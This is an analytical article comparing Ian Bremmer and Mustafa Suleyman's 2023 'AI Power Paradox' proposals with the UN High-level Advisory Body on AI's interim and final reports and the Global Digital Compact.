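# Ian Bremmer and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence

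## Bremmer's 2023 proposal, his appointment and the interim report

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), to recommend how the world might govern AI. The group published an interim report that December and a final report with seven recommendations in September 2024. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a policy dialogue along lines the group had proposed. One member of the Advisory Body was Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group and the media company GZERO Media.

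Bremmer published a plan for global AI institutions ten weeks before the UN announced his appointment. The plan is specific enough to compare item by item with the UN's later work.

### The AI power paradox

Bremmer wrote the plan with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who was then running a start-up, Inflection AI. The journal *Foreign Affairs* published it in August 2023 as *The AI Power Paradox*.

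They begin with how AI differs from technologies that governments already know how to regulate. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. AI capabilities also spread quickly. Within three years of OpenAI's release of GPT-3, a leading language model of its day, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet within days of its launch. Almost all of the technology is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Software for driving cars, for example, can also drive tanks. Bremmer and Suleyman grant that older technologies had some of these traits but argue that AI is the first to combine them all. This leads to the "AI power paradox," in which AI's rapid evolution creates policy problems and also makes them progressively harder to solve.

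Bremmer explained the title differently in PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023). When Walter Isaacson asked him what it meant, he said that heads of state now treated AI as a top priority, but companies controlled it.

Much of the essay depends on this point about companies. Outside China, a handful of firms decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where, and because the firms guard their methods, hardly anybody else understands the systems. Bremmer calls this a technopolar order, in which technology companies hold, in their own domains, power once reserved for states. Governments could in principle catch up, but the European Union took a decade or more to regulate social media and other platforms, and AI moves faster. Governments would be no better off if today's big firms lost their lead, because cheap open-source development would then spread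 control among many smaller players.

Suleyman's position was awkward because he headed an AI company while arguing that AI companies should take part in negotiations. He and Bremmer disclose his job and set limits on the companies' role. States would keep a final veto and would have to guard against companies bending the rules in their own favour. At a meeting that autumn, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer said he was "not super comfortable" with companies and governments ruling jointly. He accepted the idea because he thought there was no time to build anything better.

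If this analysis is right, neither a pause in AI development nor arms control on the nuclear model will work. Some industry leaders had called for a pause, but Bremmer and Suleyman argue that Washington and Beijing would both see one as unilateral disarmament, because each fears the other's lead more than it fears the technology. This is a prediction about governments, and it does not show that a pause would do harm if they agreed to one. Others wanted nuclear-style arms control, but nuclear weapons are difficult and expensive to develop and are controlled by governments, whereas AI models are easy to steal and copy and belong to private firms. Restricting the sale of advanced chips can slow the training of a new model, but it is much less effective once the model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips.

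### Principles borrowed from finance

*The AI power paradox* proposes "technoprudentialism", which means identifying and limiting AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation. The term is modelled on macroprudential policy, in which financial authorities watch for weaknesses across the whole system as well as in single banks. Bremmer (2023) gave a political reason for the comparison in a video with the same title. He argued that the United States, China and the Europeans disagree about a great deal but cooperate in the bodies that oversee global finance, because none of them can risk letting it break. The analogy therefore holds only if governments fear an AI disaster as much as they fear a banking collapse, and by 2023 AI had caused nothing comparable to the 2008 financial crisis.

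Bremmer and Suleyman proposed five principles to guide the new institutions. They gave their reasons in the essay and in a shorter restatement that December, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023).

- Precautionary: some of AI's possible harms are irreversible and have no obvious upper limit, so rules should prevent them, and developers should have to show that a system is reasonably safe.
- Agile: a rule that legislators pass today may be irrelevant in a few months, and public institutions tend to harden.
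- Inclusive: governments neither control AI nor fully understand it. Companies should therefore attend the summits and sign the agreements, with scientists, trade unions and civil society also present.
- Impermeable: in climate policy every country's cuts add up, but in AI safety the weakest participant sets the level for everybody, because a single dangerous model can spread anywhere. Joining should be easy and leaving costly, and the rules should cover the supply chain from chip factories to users.
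- Targeted: AI is a general-purpose technology, and the tools that work against disinformation will not work against a system that escapes human control.

The fourth principle is the most demanding because it requires nearly every country and company to take part. Bremmer and his co-author concede that few powerful constituencies want AI contained.

In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, his summary of the essay, Bremmer wrote that the real catastrophic threat was people using AI tools for malicious or unintended purposes. He called the danger of an AI that improves itself beyond human control existential but speculative. He added that disagreement about which danger mattered most hardly affected policy, because with so much unknown, governments should prepare for the worst anyway.

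### Three proposed regimes

On these principles Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to build at least three institutions, or "regimes".

The least contentious was a scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC, which the UN set up in 1988, brings together scientists from many countries to review published research and report to governments on how the climate is changing, what the effects will be and what can be done. It does no research of its own. An AI counterpart would regularly assess the state of the technology, its risks and the technical options for policy. Bremmer argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that countries are much more likely to write good rules once they agree on the nature of the problem. The parallel is imperfect because climate scientists publish most of their evidence, while AI companies keep much of theirs private. Suleyman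 told Isaacson that the panel would need access to all the largest laboratories to test and audit their models, which is much more access than the IPCC has needed.

The second regime would manage the rivalry between the United States and China. The two governments would agree on guardrails that a third party proposed and policed, with arms-control methods of monitoring and verification for advanced chips and data centres. This would bring back part of the nuclear model, but only for hardware, which is consistent because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres but cannot count copies of a file. Bremmer told Isaacson it would probably take "a few slaps in the face", meaning AI crises, before the two governments saw how much they had to work together.

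The proposal included a Geotechnology Stability Board to handle AI crises, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments founded in 2009 after the financial crisis. That organisation brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies to look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate the response. Its AI counterpart would try to prevent AI emergencies and respond to any that occurred. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, as regulators do with banks too important to fail, and stop them from using lenient jurisdictions to avoid regulation. It would also police open-source AI, with the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that somebody had uploaded or direct national authorities to do so.

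This last power goes well beyond those of the Financial Stability Board, which cannot compel its members to do anything and whose standards bind nobody until national authorities adopt them. The essay's own evidence also counts against takedown orders. Llama spread within days, and an order that arrives after thousands of people have copied a model removes only one copy. The proposed board would have to act before release or within hours of it, and the essay has little on how it could.

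Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised a different kind of objection from the audience at the Council on Foreign Relations. He complained that Bremmer and Suleyman had passed over almost a decade of work on AI governance at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Bremmer replied that the work existed but that national leaders had not made it a priority until the past year. This is a fair account of what changed in 2023, but it answers only half of the complaint, because the essay calls for "starting from scratch" and Rotenberg was arguing that this was unnecessary.

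### The Advisory Body

At the same meeting, Bremmer mentioned that the UN would soon announce a high-level panel on AI and said it was appropriate for the UN to create an IPCC for AI. Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023. In his remarks, which the UN released as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways of using AI to speed up the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The results were to feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology and AI that member states adopted in September 2024.

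The group could only advise. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, wrote that it would have "little power itself", but that its advice might determine the form of a future UN agency for AI.

The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists ministers and officials from the United Arab Emirates, Spain and Singapore, executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, academics from China, Russia and Senegal, a Franciscan friar who lectures at a pontifical university, and a co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. All of them served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. That independence is hard to ensure, and reporters asked about conflicts of interest. Henshall quotes a senior UN official's answer that "impartiality will come about organically" once the various interests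 were brought together. Bremmer and Suleyman had relied on a similar expectation when they argued for including companies.

Sources differ on whether the group had 38 or 39 members, and Bremmer has used both figures. Both are defensible. The official list has 39 names and gives a country for everyone except Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. The terms of reference provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", and Gill is almost certainly the member Secretary. The UN's later *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* lists 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations.

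Bremmer was an ordinary member of the advisory body, one of four people on its Executive Committee, and a rapporteur, the person who drafts a committee's report and presents it to others. The others on the Executive Committee were Marietje Schaake, a Dutch specialist in technology policy at Stanford University, and the two co-chairs: Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Schaake was also a rapporteur, as she and Bremmer explained in a column that ran under his name, *Artificial intelligence is rare bright spot for global governance* (2024). The World's radio item *UN might soon have an intergovernmental panel on AI* (2024) introduced Bremmer as the rapporteur "who wrote the proposal", which gives him too much of the credit. A rapporteur can shape emphasis and wording, but the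 conclusions belong to the group.

The Advisory Body no longer exists. Its terms of reference gave it one year, which the Secretary-General could extend, but the UN's account lists its term as 12 months from 26 October 2023 and describes it in the past tense. Bremmer is therefore a former member and rapporteur, though some biographical notes are out of date. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' profile *Ian Bremmer* uses the present tense for his role as rapporteur, and a byline from September 2026 still calls him a member.

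Bremmer also supported an effort outside the UN. On 27 October 2023, the day of the Advisory Body's first meeting, he was among the signatories of Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues' *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), along with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The proposal called for an expert panel like the IPCC, confined to safety and security, that would start as a "purely fact-finding exercise" and avoid any regulatory power. Of the three regimes in the August essay, this was the one that company heads and policy experts could readily endorse. It was also narrower than Guterres's brief, which gave development at least as much weight as danger.

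### The interim report of December 2023

The Advisory Body finished its first report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in under two months. The report does not recommend any particular institution because the members wanted to agree on what global governance had to do before choosing the bodies to do it. They described the text as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse on every point, so any single sentence may not reflect Bremmer's opinion.

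The interim report set out five guiding principles. AI governance should be inclusive, by and for the benefit of all. It should serve the public interest. It should develop in step with data governance, including the governance of shared pools of public data. It should be universal, working through a network of institutions and involving business and civil society as well as states. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals.

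This list and Bremmer and Suleyman's share only one word, "inclusive", and its meaning differs between them. In the essay it chiefly means including technology companies in governance. The Advisory Body used it to mean including the people and countries, above all in the global South, that had little access to AI and little say over it. The members also wanted ways to engage companies, but wrote that self-regulation would not be enough and that states must consistently enforce binding norms. Some of the essay's other principles appear outside the Advisory Body's list. The members wrote that governance should be agile, like the technology, and that scientific uncertainty about risks did not justify inaction.

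The heart of the report is a set of seven functions, for many of which the members pointed to existing institutions as inspiration.

| Function | Existing examples or building blocks |
|---|---|
| Assess AI's direction and effects regularly | The IPCC |
| Make different countries' rules compatible under a global framework | Existing UN forums, such as UNESCO |
| Harmonise standards, safety and risk management | A network of the new national AI safety institutes |
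| Support the use of AI for economic and social benefit | International bodies for payments and against money laundering |
| Share talent, computing power, data and open-source models | The particle-physics laboratory CERN |
| Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Macroprudential policy, nuclear safety reporting, disease surveillance |
| Secure compliance and accountability | The World Trade Organization, UN human rights reviews |

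The first function is the scientific body proposed in the essay, but on a much faster schedule. The members suggested that it produce findings "say every six months", whereas the IPCC takes several years to complete a full assessment. They thought the UN could have such a process running within 6 to 12 months, and described their own group as, in a way, the start of it.

The sixth function reflects Bremmer's other institutional idea. To protect global stability from AI, the members suggested "a techno-prudential model" similar to the framework that central banks use. The essay had coined the term, without the hyphen. The report does not credit the idea to anyone, but it probably came from Bremmer, who was on the Executive Committee. The members added the condition that the model must be grounded in human rights, which he and Suleyman had not included. They also listed an emergency response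 capacity with "off-switches", which resembles the essay's proposed power to take down dangerous models. They allowed 36 months for this capacity and for enforcement and verification, the longest period in their timetable.

The interim report leaves out the arrangement between Washington and Beijing. It mentions verification, but as a check that AI systems comply with international law. It does not propose inspecting chips or data centres, and none of the seven functions deals with the two leading AI powers as a pair. A group under a universal organisation, with members from both countries, was perhaps never likely to single them out.

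On the day the report was released, the Executive Committee made its case to the public in an op-ed by Bremmer, Artigas and two colleagues. *What Global AI Governance Must Do* argued that only the UN had the inclusive legitimacy to organise a global response. This was at least a change of emphasis for Bremmer, who had told Isaacson in August that his stability board "isn't like the United Nations" and would work more like the response to the 2008 financial crisis. The op-ed combined the two ideas, calling for an objective assessment of where AI was heading, an observatory to study its effects on society, and a capacity to monitor and respond to destabilising incidents "as major central banks do in the face of financial crises". Its proposals went as far as "enforcement action".

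To respond to AI crises as central banks respond to financial ones, an international body would need considerable resources and powers. In a crisis a central bank can lend money the same day, and it often has legal powers over the banks that need the money. Bremmer and his co-authors did not identify what an international body would have that AI companies needed, or who would give it the right to intervene. They called their recommendations "a floor, not a ceiling" and left the choice of institutions to the final report.

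## The final report of September 2024 compared with Bremmer's essay

The interim report had left open which institutions should govern AI. On 19 September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body addressed that question in its final report, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, which made seven recommendations. None would create a body that could give orders to governments or companies, although Bremmer and Suleyman had wanted at least one such body.

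### Consultations and the three gaps

The members spent much of 2024 consulting. They held 18 sessions, called "deep dives", with more than 500 experts on subjects such as children, agriculture, and peace and security. They also received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. According to the advisory body's timeline, the full group met in person three times, in New York in December 2023, Geneva in March 2024 and Singapore in late May. The United Nations says drafting took less than three months. Like the interim report, the final report is a majority consensus.

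In May 2024 the office of the UN technology envoy also surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the group, asking how much they worried that various harms would grow over the next 18 months. Of these experts, 78 per cent were concerned about damage to the reliability of public information, 75 per cent about the use of AI by states in armed conflict, and 72 per cent about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. Bremmer had ranked the dangers in much the same order in 2023, with human misuse ahead of loss of control. The survey only weakly supports that ranking, because the office invited people from its own and the members' networks, and an 18-month horizon leaves out slower dangers.

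From all this the members concluded that the world's arrangements for AI had three gaps, in representation, coordination and implementation.

To measure representation, the final report counted the countries that were party to seven international AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the statements from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. The seven members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven initiatives, and 118 countries were party to none. No other country could have been party to all seven, because one of them was a G7 statement.

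The figure of 118 is more informative. It includes 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. The count shows which countries the main clubs had left out, but it excludes regional agreements and the UN's own instruments, and many of the 118 had a say elsewhere. Membership also changed over time. For example, China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 but not the Seoul statement six months later.

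The coordination gap is that many bodies write rules and standards but have no reliable way to make them compatible. The UN has the same problem internally. The members listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding.

The members used the term "implementation gap" to mean that promises often lead to no action. Compliance is voluntary, and many countries lack the money and skills to do what they have agreed to do.

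### The proposed panel and the proposed dialogue

The first recommendation was an international scientific panel. Its main product would be an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agree and where more research is needed. The panel would also publish a quarterly digest on an area where AI might help meet the Sustainable Development Goals. If a new risk or a serious gap in governance emerged, it could issue a special report at once.

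The Advisory Body suggested starting the panel with 30 to 50 experts from many disciplines, who would volunteer in a personal capacity. Governments could nominate candidates and people could nominate themselves, much as Guterres had recruited the Advisory Body. The panel would have a first term of three to five years, meet in person perhaps twice a year, and decide its findings independently.

The members named the IPCC among their models, along with UN-linked and other scientific bodies on atomic radiation, biodiversity and Antarctica, but warned against copying any of them directly. Their proposal differs from the IPCC most in speed. The IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). An annual report would suit a technology that changes within months, though it would give the scientists far less time to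 settle their disagreements.

The panel would also have no right to inspect companies' models, a power Suleyman had wanted. The members hoped that companies would share information and that researchers would treat the UN as a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas, but a company could decline to share anything embarrassing.

The second recommendation was a policy dialogue on AI governance, to be held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One session might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. At each, governments would compare their national approaches and then hear from outsiders, mainly technology companies and civil society. The dialogue was meant to spread good practice and make different countries' rules compatible. The members considered global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests differ too much.

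Governments would also use the dialogue to voluntarily tell each other about serious AI incidents, meaning those that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their own agencies. The members compared this with how states share information on nuclear safety and disease outbreaks, but treaties in those fields require governments to report certain events. Governments have the strongest motive to keep quiet about the failures that others most need to know about. Because the meetings would be six months apart, the dialogue could help countries learn from past emergencies but not manage one in progress.

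The panel's annual survey of risks would help set the dialogue's agenda, and the dialogue would discuss the panel's reports. The members compared the two bodies to the IPCC and the annual UN climate conference, a comparison that Bremmer and Suleyman had also drawn. Unlike the climate conference, where governments negotiate under a treaty, the proposed dialogue would have no treaty and no decisions to make.

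The other five recommendations were these:

- An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards, debate their quality and identify where new ones are necessary.
- A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres that offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
- A global fund for AI would collect money and donated resources from public and private sources and use them to help countries that cannot otherwise obtain computing power, data and models.
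- A global AI data framework would set common definitions and standards for training data and encourage safe ways of sharing it, such as trusts that control access on the owners' behalf.
- A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other bodies and coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

### The decision against an agency

Guterres's terms of reference had invited the members to make detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency. They considered one and decided against it for the time being.

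The Advisory Body gave several reasons. It wrote that nobody in its consultations had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Member states showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. Enforcement would also require treaty obligations, and governments had not agreed to any. The Advisory Body's members wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Some of the people they consulted had asked for more, including a new body with "muscle and teeth".

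The first of these reasons bears on whether the world needs an agency, while the others concern what governments would accept in 2024. The members were open about this, writing that they had hesitated between aiming for what was feasible and aiming high, and had resolved to do both.

The final report's closing discussion of institutions named three developments that could strengthen the case for an international AI agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and any sign of "superintelligence", which the report said was absent from the AI of the day. Member states would decide whether to begin setting up the agency, which might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

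These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the members' own warning that AI moves so fast that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. The members proposed that experts keep watch, with the scientific panel commissioning research on the question. But they offered no test for deciding when a system had become uncontrollable, and treaties are slow. The control of chemical weapons, one of the precedents they cited, began with the Hague Convention of 1899 and reached a full ban only in 1993.

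### The essay's three regimes

Of the three regimes proposed in *The AI power paradox*, the Advisory Body kept the scientific body almost intact. It also kept the IPCC as a model, but gave the panel more work on development and removed technical policy solutions from its tasks.

The members also agreed with much of the essay's diagnosis. They saw a "mismatch" between the dominance of private companies in AI and the "Westphalian system", in which sovereign states conduct international politics. They added that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. This is a milder version of Bremmer's idea of a technopolar order, and the members drew more modest conclusions from it.

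The final report omits the essay's regime for the United States and China, including its checks on chips and data centres. Verification appears in the report only as a task for the agency that the members declined to recommend and as part of testing military AI. The members observed that two countries hold half of the world's largest data centres, but did not name them in that passage. The closest they came to the essay's idea was the hope that a UN dialogue would help states with differing views build confidence and keep lines of communication open for a crisis.

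The Geotechnology Stability Board is also missing from the final report. The members discussed the Financial Stability Board only as one of several past institutions with lessons for AI, and praised it for identifying financial risks nimbly and without a treaty. They thought governments might need a similar institution once the risks of AI became clearer. They dropped the interim report's timetable for an emergency response capacity, along with the phrase "techno-prudential model", the clearest trace of Bremmer's vocabulary.

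The final report does not include the essay's proposed power to take down dangerous models. It discusses takedowns only for deepfakes and other deceptive content. The two texts also differ on open-source AI. Bremmer and Suleyman had treated open models mainly as something to police. The Advisory Body's members also saw risks in them, but wanted poorer countries to have more open models and proposed that the global fund support a repository of AI models. They left possible limits on openness for the most advanced systems as a topic for policy workshops.

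### The five principles

Every principle in the essay has some counterpart in the final report, but the advisory body's members usually kept the aim and left out the means of enforcing it.

| Principle in the essay | Closest counterpart in the final report |
|---|---|
| Precautionary: prevent harm in advance, and make developers show that systems are reasonably safe | A warning that waiting for a threat may be too late, with no general duty on developers |
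| Agile: adapt as the technology changes | The same aim, pursued through a small office and frequent reports |
| Inclusive: bring companies into summits and agreements | Companies take part in discussions, and the emphasis is on countries left out so far |
| Impermeable: cover everyone, and make leaving costly | Governance must "span the globe", but nobody has to join and leaving costs nothing |
| Targeted: keep a taxonomy of AI's effects and fit tools to each | Risks grouped by who is vulnerable to them, within a "holistic" approach |

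Bremmer and Suleyman's burden of proof would have applied to every AI developer. The closest provisions in the final report cover special cases, so the developer of an ordinary chatbot could sell it without having to prove anything. The members wanted states to require weapons manufacturers to carry out legal and technical reviews, and their summary of the session on children called for mandatory assessments of how AI systems affect children.

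In their essay, Bremmer and Suleyman also proposed that companies sign international agreements and be bound by them. They argued that any regime that excluded the companies would fail. Under the Advisory Body's plan, companies would speak in the second part of each dialogue session, sit on the standards exchange, and be able to contribute to the fund and help govern it, but they would not sign any agreements. The plan therefore included companies without binding them, which is easier for them to accept than the essay's proposal.

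### What the report added for poorer countries

Bremmer and Suleyman had predicted that countries in the global South would again be left behind, but none of their three regimes was meant to prevent it. The Advisory Body devoted three of its seven recommendations to the problem: the capacity network, the fund and the data framework.

The members based these on the uneven distribution of computing power. They wrote that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters that could train large AI models was in a developing country, but conceded that this was a rough measure because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. They also cited a second survey, of just over 120 experts, in which 46 per cent thought AI likely to bring major progress on the Sustainable Development Goals within three years in richer countries, compared with 21 per cent for poorer ones. That survey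 closed ten days before the report was due, so it can have had little influence on the recommendations.

The members intended the fund for small and medium-sized models, such as one that could train farmers in their own language, and for shared facilities where local developers could adapt existing models. They did not promise poorer countries the computing power that even rich companies struggle to buy.

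Even so, the Advisory Body estimated that the work would take between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including donated resources. Judging by its own figures, that would be hard to raise. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which it gave as an existing example, received $57.7 million in 2023, less than a sixth of the minimum the AI fund would need each year. The Advisory Body was counting on companies for part of the money, but private donors had given the Joint SDG Fund only $83,155 since 2017.

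### How much the likeness can prove

The close match on the scientific panel does not show that Bremmer, as a rapporteur, brought the idea to the UN, because the comparison with the IPCC was common in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in July, a month before the essay appeared, and listed the IPCC as a similar institution. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a similar global panel on AI (ANSA, 2023). Any of the 39 members of the Advisory Body could have come across the idea without reading Bremmer.

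The paper by Ho and colleagues is a useful comparison because none of its 11 authors served on the Advisory Body. Besides the commission, they proposed an international partnership to give underserved societies access to advanced AI, which resembles the fund and the capacity network. They also described an organisation that would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance, much like the agency that the members left as an option for later. Their paper anticipates the final report at least as well as Bremmer's essay does, so the essay's similarity to the report does not prove that it influenced the report.

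Bremmer may still have argued persuasively for the panel inside the group. The published text does not show whether he did, because the members did not attribute their proposals to individuals. For the same reason, the absence of a stability board does not show that he had given up on one. He may have argued for it and lost, or never raised it because he thought governments would not accept it.

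## How Bremmer defended the report, and what critics said

In September 2024, Bremmer explained more bluntly in public than the final report did why it proposed no agency. On 21 September, two days after the report's release, he chaired a discussion at the UN with four other members of the Advisory Body and two guests, transcribed in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024). When Carme Artigas, the co-chair, defended the decision not to propose an agency, Bremmer added that governments "were not ready to approve that" and that an agency would have come to nothing if the group had announced one. He also said that arms control agreements on AI between the United States and China "will be required", but that this was not the day's subject. He therefore still wanted part of the essay's second regime but did not expect this UN process to supply it. He said the UN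 had little money and little power, but had the advantage of being able to start conversations nobody else was having, which everybody then took up.

The previous evening, American public television had broadcast Bremmer's interview with Guterres. In the introduction, transcribed in GZERO Media's *UN Secretary-General António Guterres on AI, Security Council reform, and global conflicts*, Bremmer disclosed that he belonged to the Advisory Body and said the work had given him "renewed optimism". Guterres called AI both the opportunity of a generation and an existential threat, and Bremmer replied that they agreed it was "first and foremost an opportunity". He contrasted AI with climate change, where powerful interests had tried to stop people from discussing the problem. He argued that nobody wanted to block AI's benefits, but that companies and governments "just don't care enough" about them.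 That argument makes sense only for AI's uses in poorer countries, since companies were already spending heavily on AI elsewhere.

The interview was friendly, as one would expect, since Bremmer was a member of the group Guterres had convened. Bremmer did raise the plan's weakest point, that only states, not companies, are members of the UN. Guterres answered that the UN would have to talk to the companies and persuade them that a minimum of common rules was in their interest.

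In the interview, Bremmer described the Global Digital Compact as an agreement on "shared principles", but GZERO Media went further in its summary of his explainer video on the summit, calling it a compact "to regulate AI". He also appeared on The TED AI Show's *The UN is speaking up about AI* (2024), released the same day as the report. TED dates the recording to 10 September, so he was promoting the plan before the public could read it. In its blurb, TED stresses AI that helps everyone "rather than just the powerful few". Bremmer took up the same theme that month at a GZERO event with Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general.

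### The October op-ed

Bremmer made his fullest case for the report in an October op-ed with his fellow rapporteur Marietje Schaake, which the Taipei Times and other newspapers printed. They began with the UN's failures over Ukraine, Gaza and the climate. They then wrote that the Summit of the Future on 22 and 23 September had tested whether the UN could deal with AI, and that "the UN passed" because member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact.

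Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* reports that close observers had feared the Compact would fail. As the summit opened, Russia proposed an amendment to the wider Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is an annex. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) describes this as a last-minute attempt to derail it. Still, adoption showed only that governments would sign a voluntary text, which is much easier than governing AI.

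In the op-ed, Bremmer and Schaake then argued that countries need a shared understanding of AI before they can govern it. They cited the IPCC, whose evidence had ended serious debate about whether to address climate change. But they had opened by complaining that climate summits produced too little action. Their example therefore supports a scientific panel as a first step but gives little reason to expect the later steps to follow.

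They then turned to what they were "most enthusiastic about", spreading AI's benefits. They argued that AI is a rare international problem with "positive-sum solutions", meaning that every party can come out ahead. Cutting emissions, by contrast, imposes costs on some people, who resist. The positive-sum claim is the boldest in the op-ed and the one that fits least easily with Bremmer's earlier work.

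Bremmer and Schaake's last argument was about legitimacy. They accepted that national governments must also regulate AI and that companies were writing their own standards, but held that only the UN could legitimately convene everyone. They added that the UN could "guarantee any resulting agreements", which is hard to believe because they had opened with a list of agreements it had failed to uphold. They said the UN's first task was to get governments to agree on the scale of the opportunities and dangers, "not to compel governance". Ten months earlier, Bremmer had signed an op-ed that raised the possibility of enforcement.

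### What states agreed to in the Global Digital Compact

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is a political agreement, not a treaty. It covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data as well as AI, and governments are to carry it out while "respecting national policies and priorities". In the AI section, member states made two firm commitments: to establish an independent scientific panel and to begin a global dialogue on AI governance. They left the design of both to negotiations over the following year.

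Bremmer and Schaake wrote that states had taken up "several" of the Advisory Body's recommendations. The table compares the seven recommendations with the first draft of the Compact from April 2024 and the text that states adopted in September.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | Draft of 1 April 2024 | Adopted text, 22 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Panel with six-monthly reports and early warnings | Panel, with no reporting schedule |
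| Policy dialogue twice a year | Annual dialogue | Dialogue, with no set frequency |
| AI standards exchange | Call on standards bodies to harmonise their work | Call on standards bodies to collaborate |
| Capacity development network | Partnerships for training, data and computing power | Similar partnerships, but no network |
| Global fund for AI | Fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 | Request for voluntary financing options |
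| Global AI data framework | Process to agree on data definitions and standards | Working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the Secretariat | Office for all digital technology | Request for a proposal for such an office |

"Several" is fair if it means the panel, the dialogue and weaker versions of some of the other five recommendations. The op-ed was also accurate in saying that states had approved the panel "in principle". It is less clear whether states got these ideas from the Advisory Body. Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations, produced the first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) on 1 April, more than five months before the Advisory Body's final report. That draft already included the panel, the dialogue, the fund and the office. The final report came out three days before states adopted the Compact, too late to change it.

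This timing worried people. In April 2024, Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that favoured some UN role in AI, urged negotiators in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* not to pre-empt the Advisory Body while it was still consulting.

The interim report, however, came out in December 2023, before the April draft. The draft repeats the report's six-month interval for scientific findings, and its aims for AI governance (scientific consensus, compatible rules, harmonised safety standards, shared benefits) closely follow the report's list of functions. The negotiators probably drew on the interim report for the panel, but they cannot have copied the fund or the office from it, because it recommended no institutions.

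Both texts may have drawn on ideas already in circulation at the UN. Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, was the Advisory Body's secretary and also worked on the Compact. The report's title also echoes an earlier policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (May 2023), in which Guterres listed governing AI "for humanity" among the areas that needed cooperation. The op-ed presents a simpler sequence, in which experts made recommendations and governments then adopted them.

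### The charge of UN overreach

Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, thought the timing suggested a "power grab" by UN headquarters. In a summer 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2024), she wrote that the core proposals had "mysteriously appeared" in the Compact while the Advisory Body was still debating them. She called the Advisory Body's consultations perfunctory and argued that the plan neglected the work of the UN's specialised agencies, which are more open to outsiders. She also feared that China and other authoritarian states would gain influence over AI through the UN, as they had tried to do with the internet at a UN telecommunications conference in Dubai a decade earlier.

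She was right about the dates, and others shared her complaint about secrecy. In July the negotiators put a third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a state objects by a deadline. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) points out that this revision, unlike the earlier ones, was still not public when states objected.

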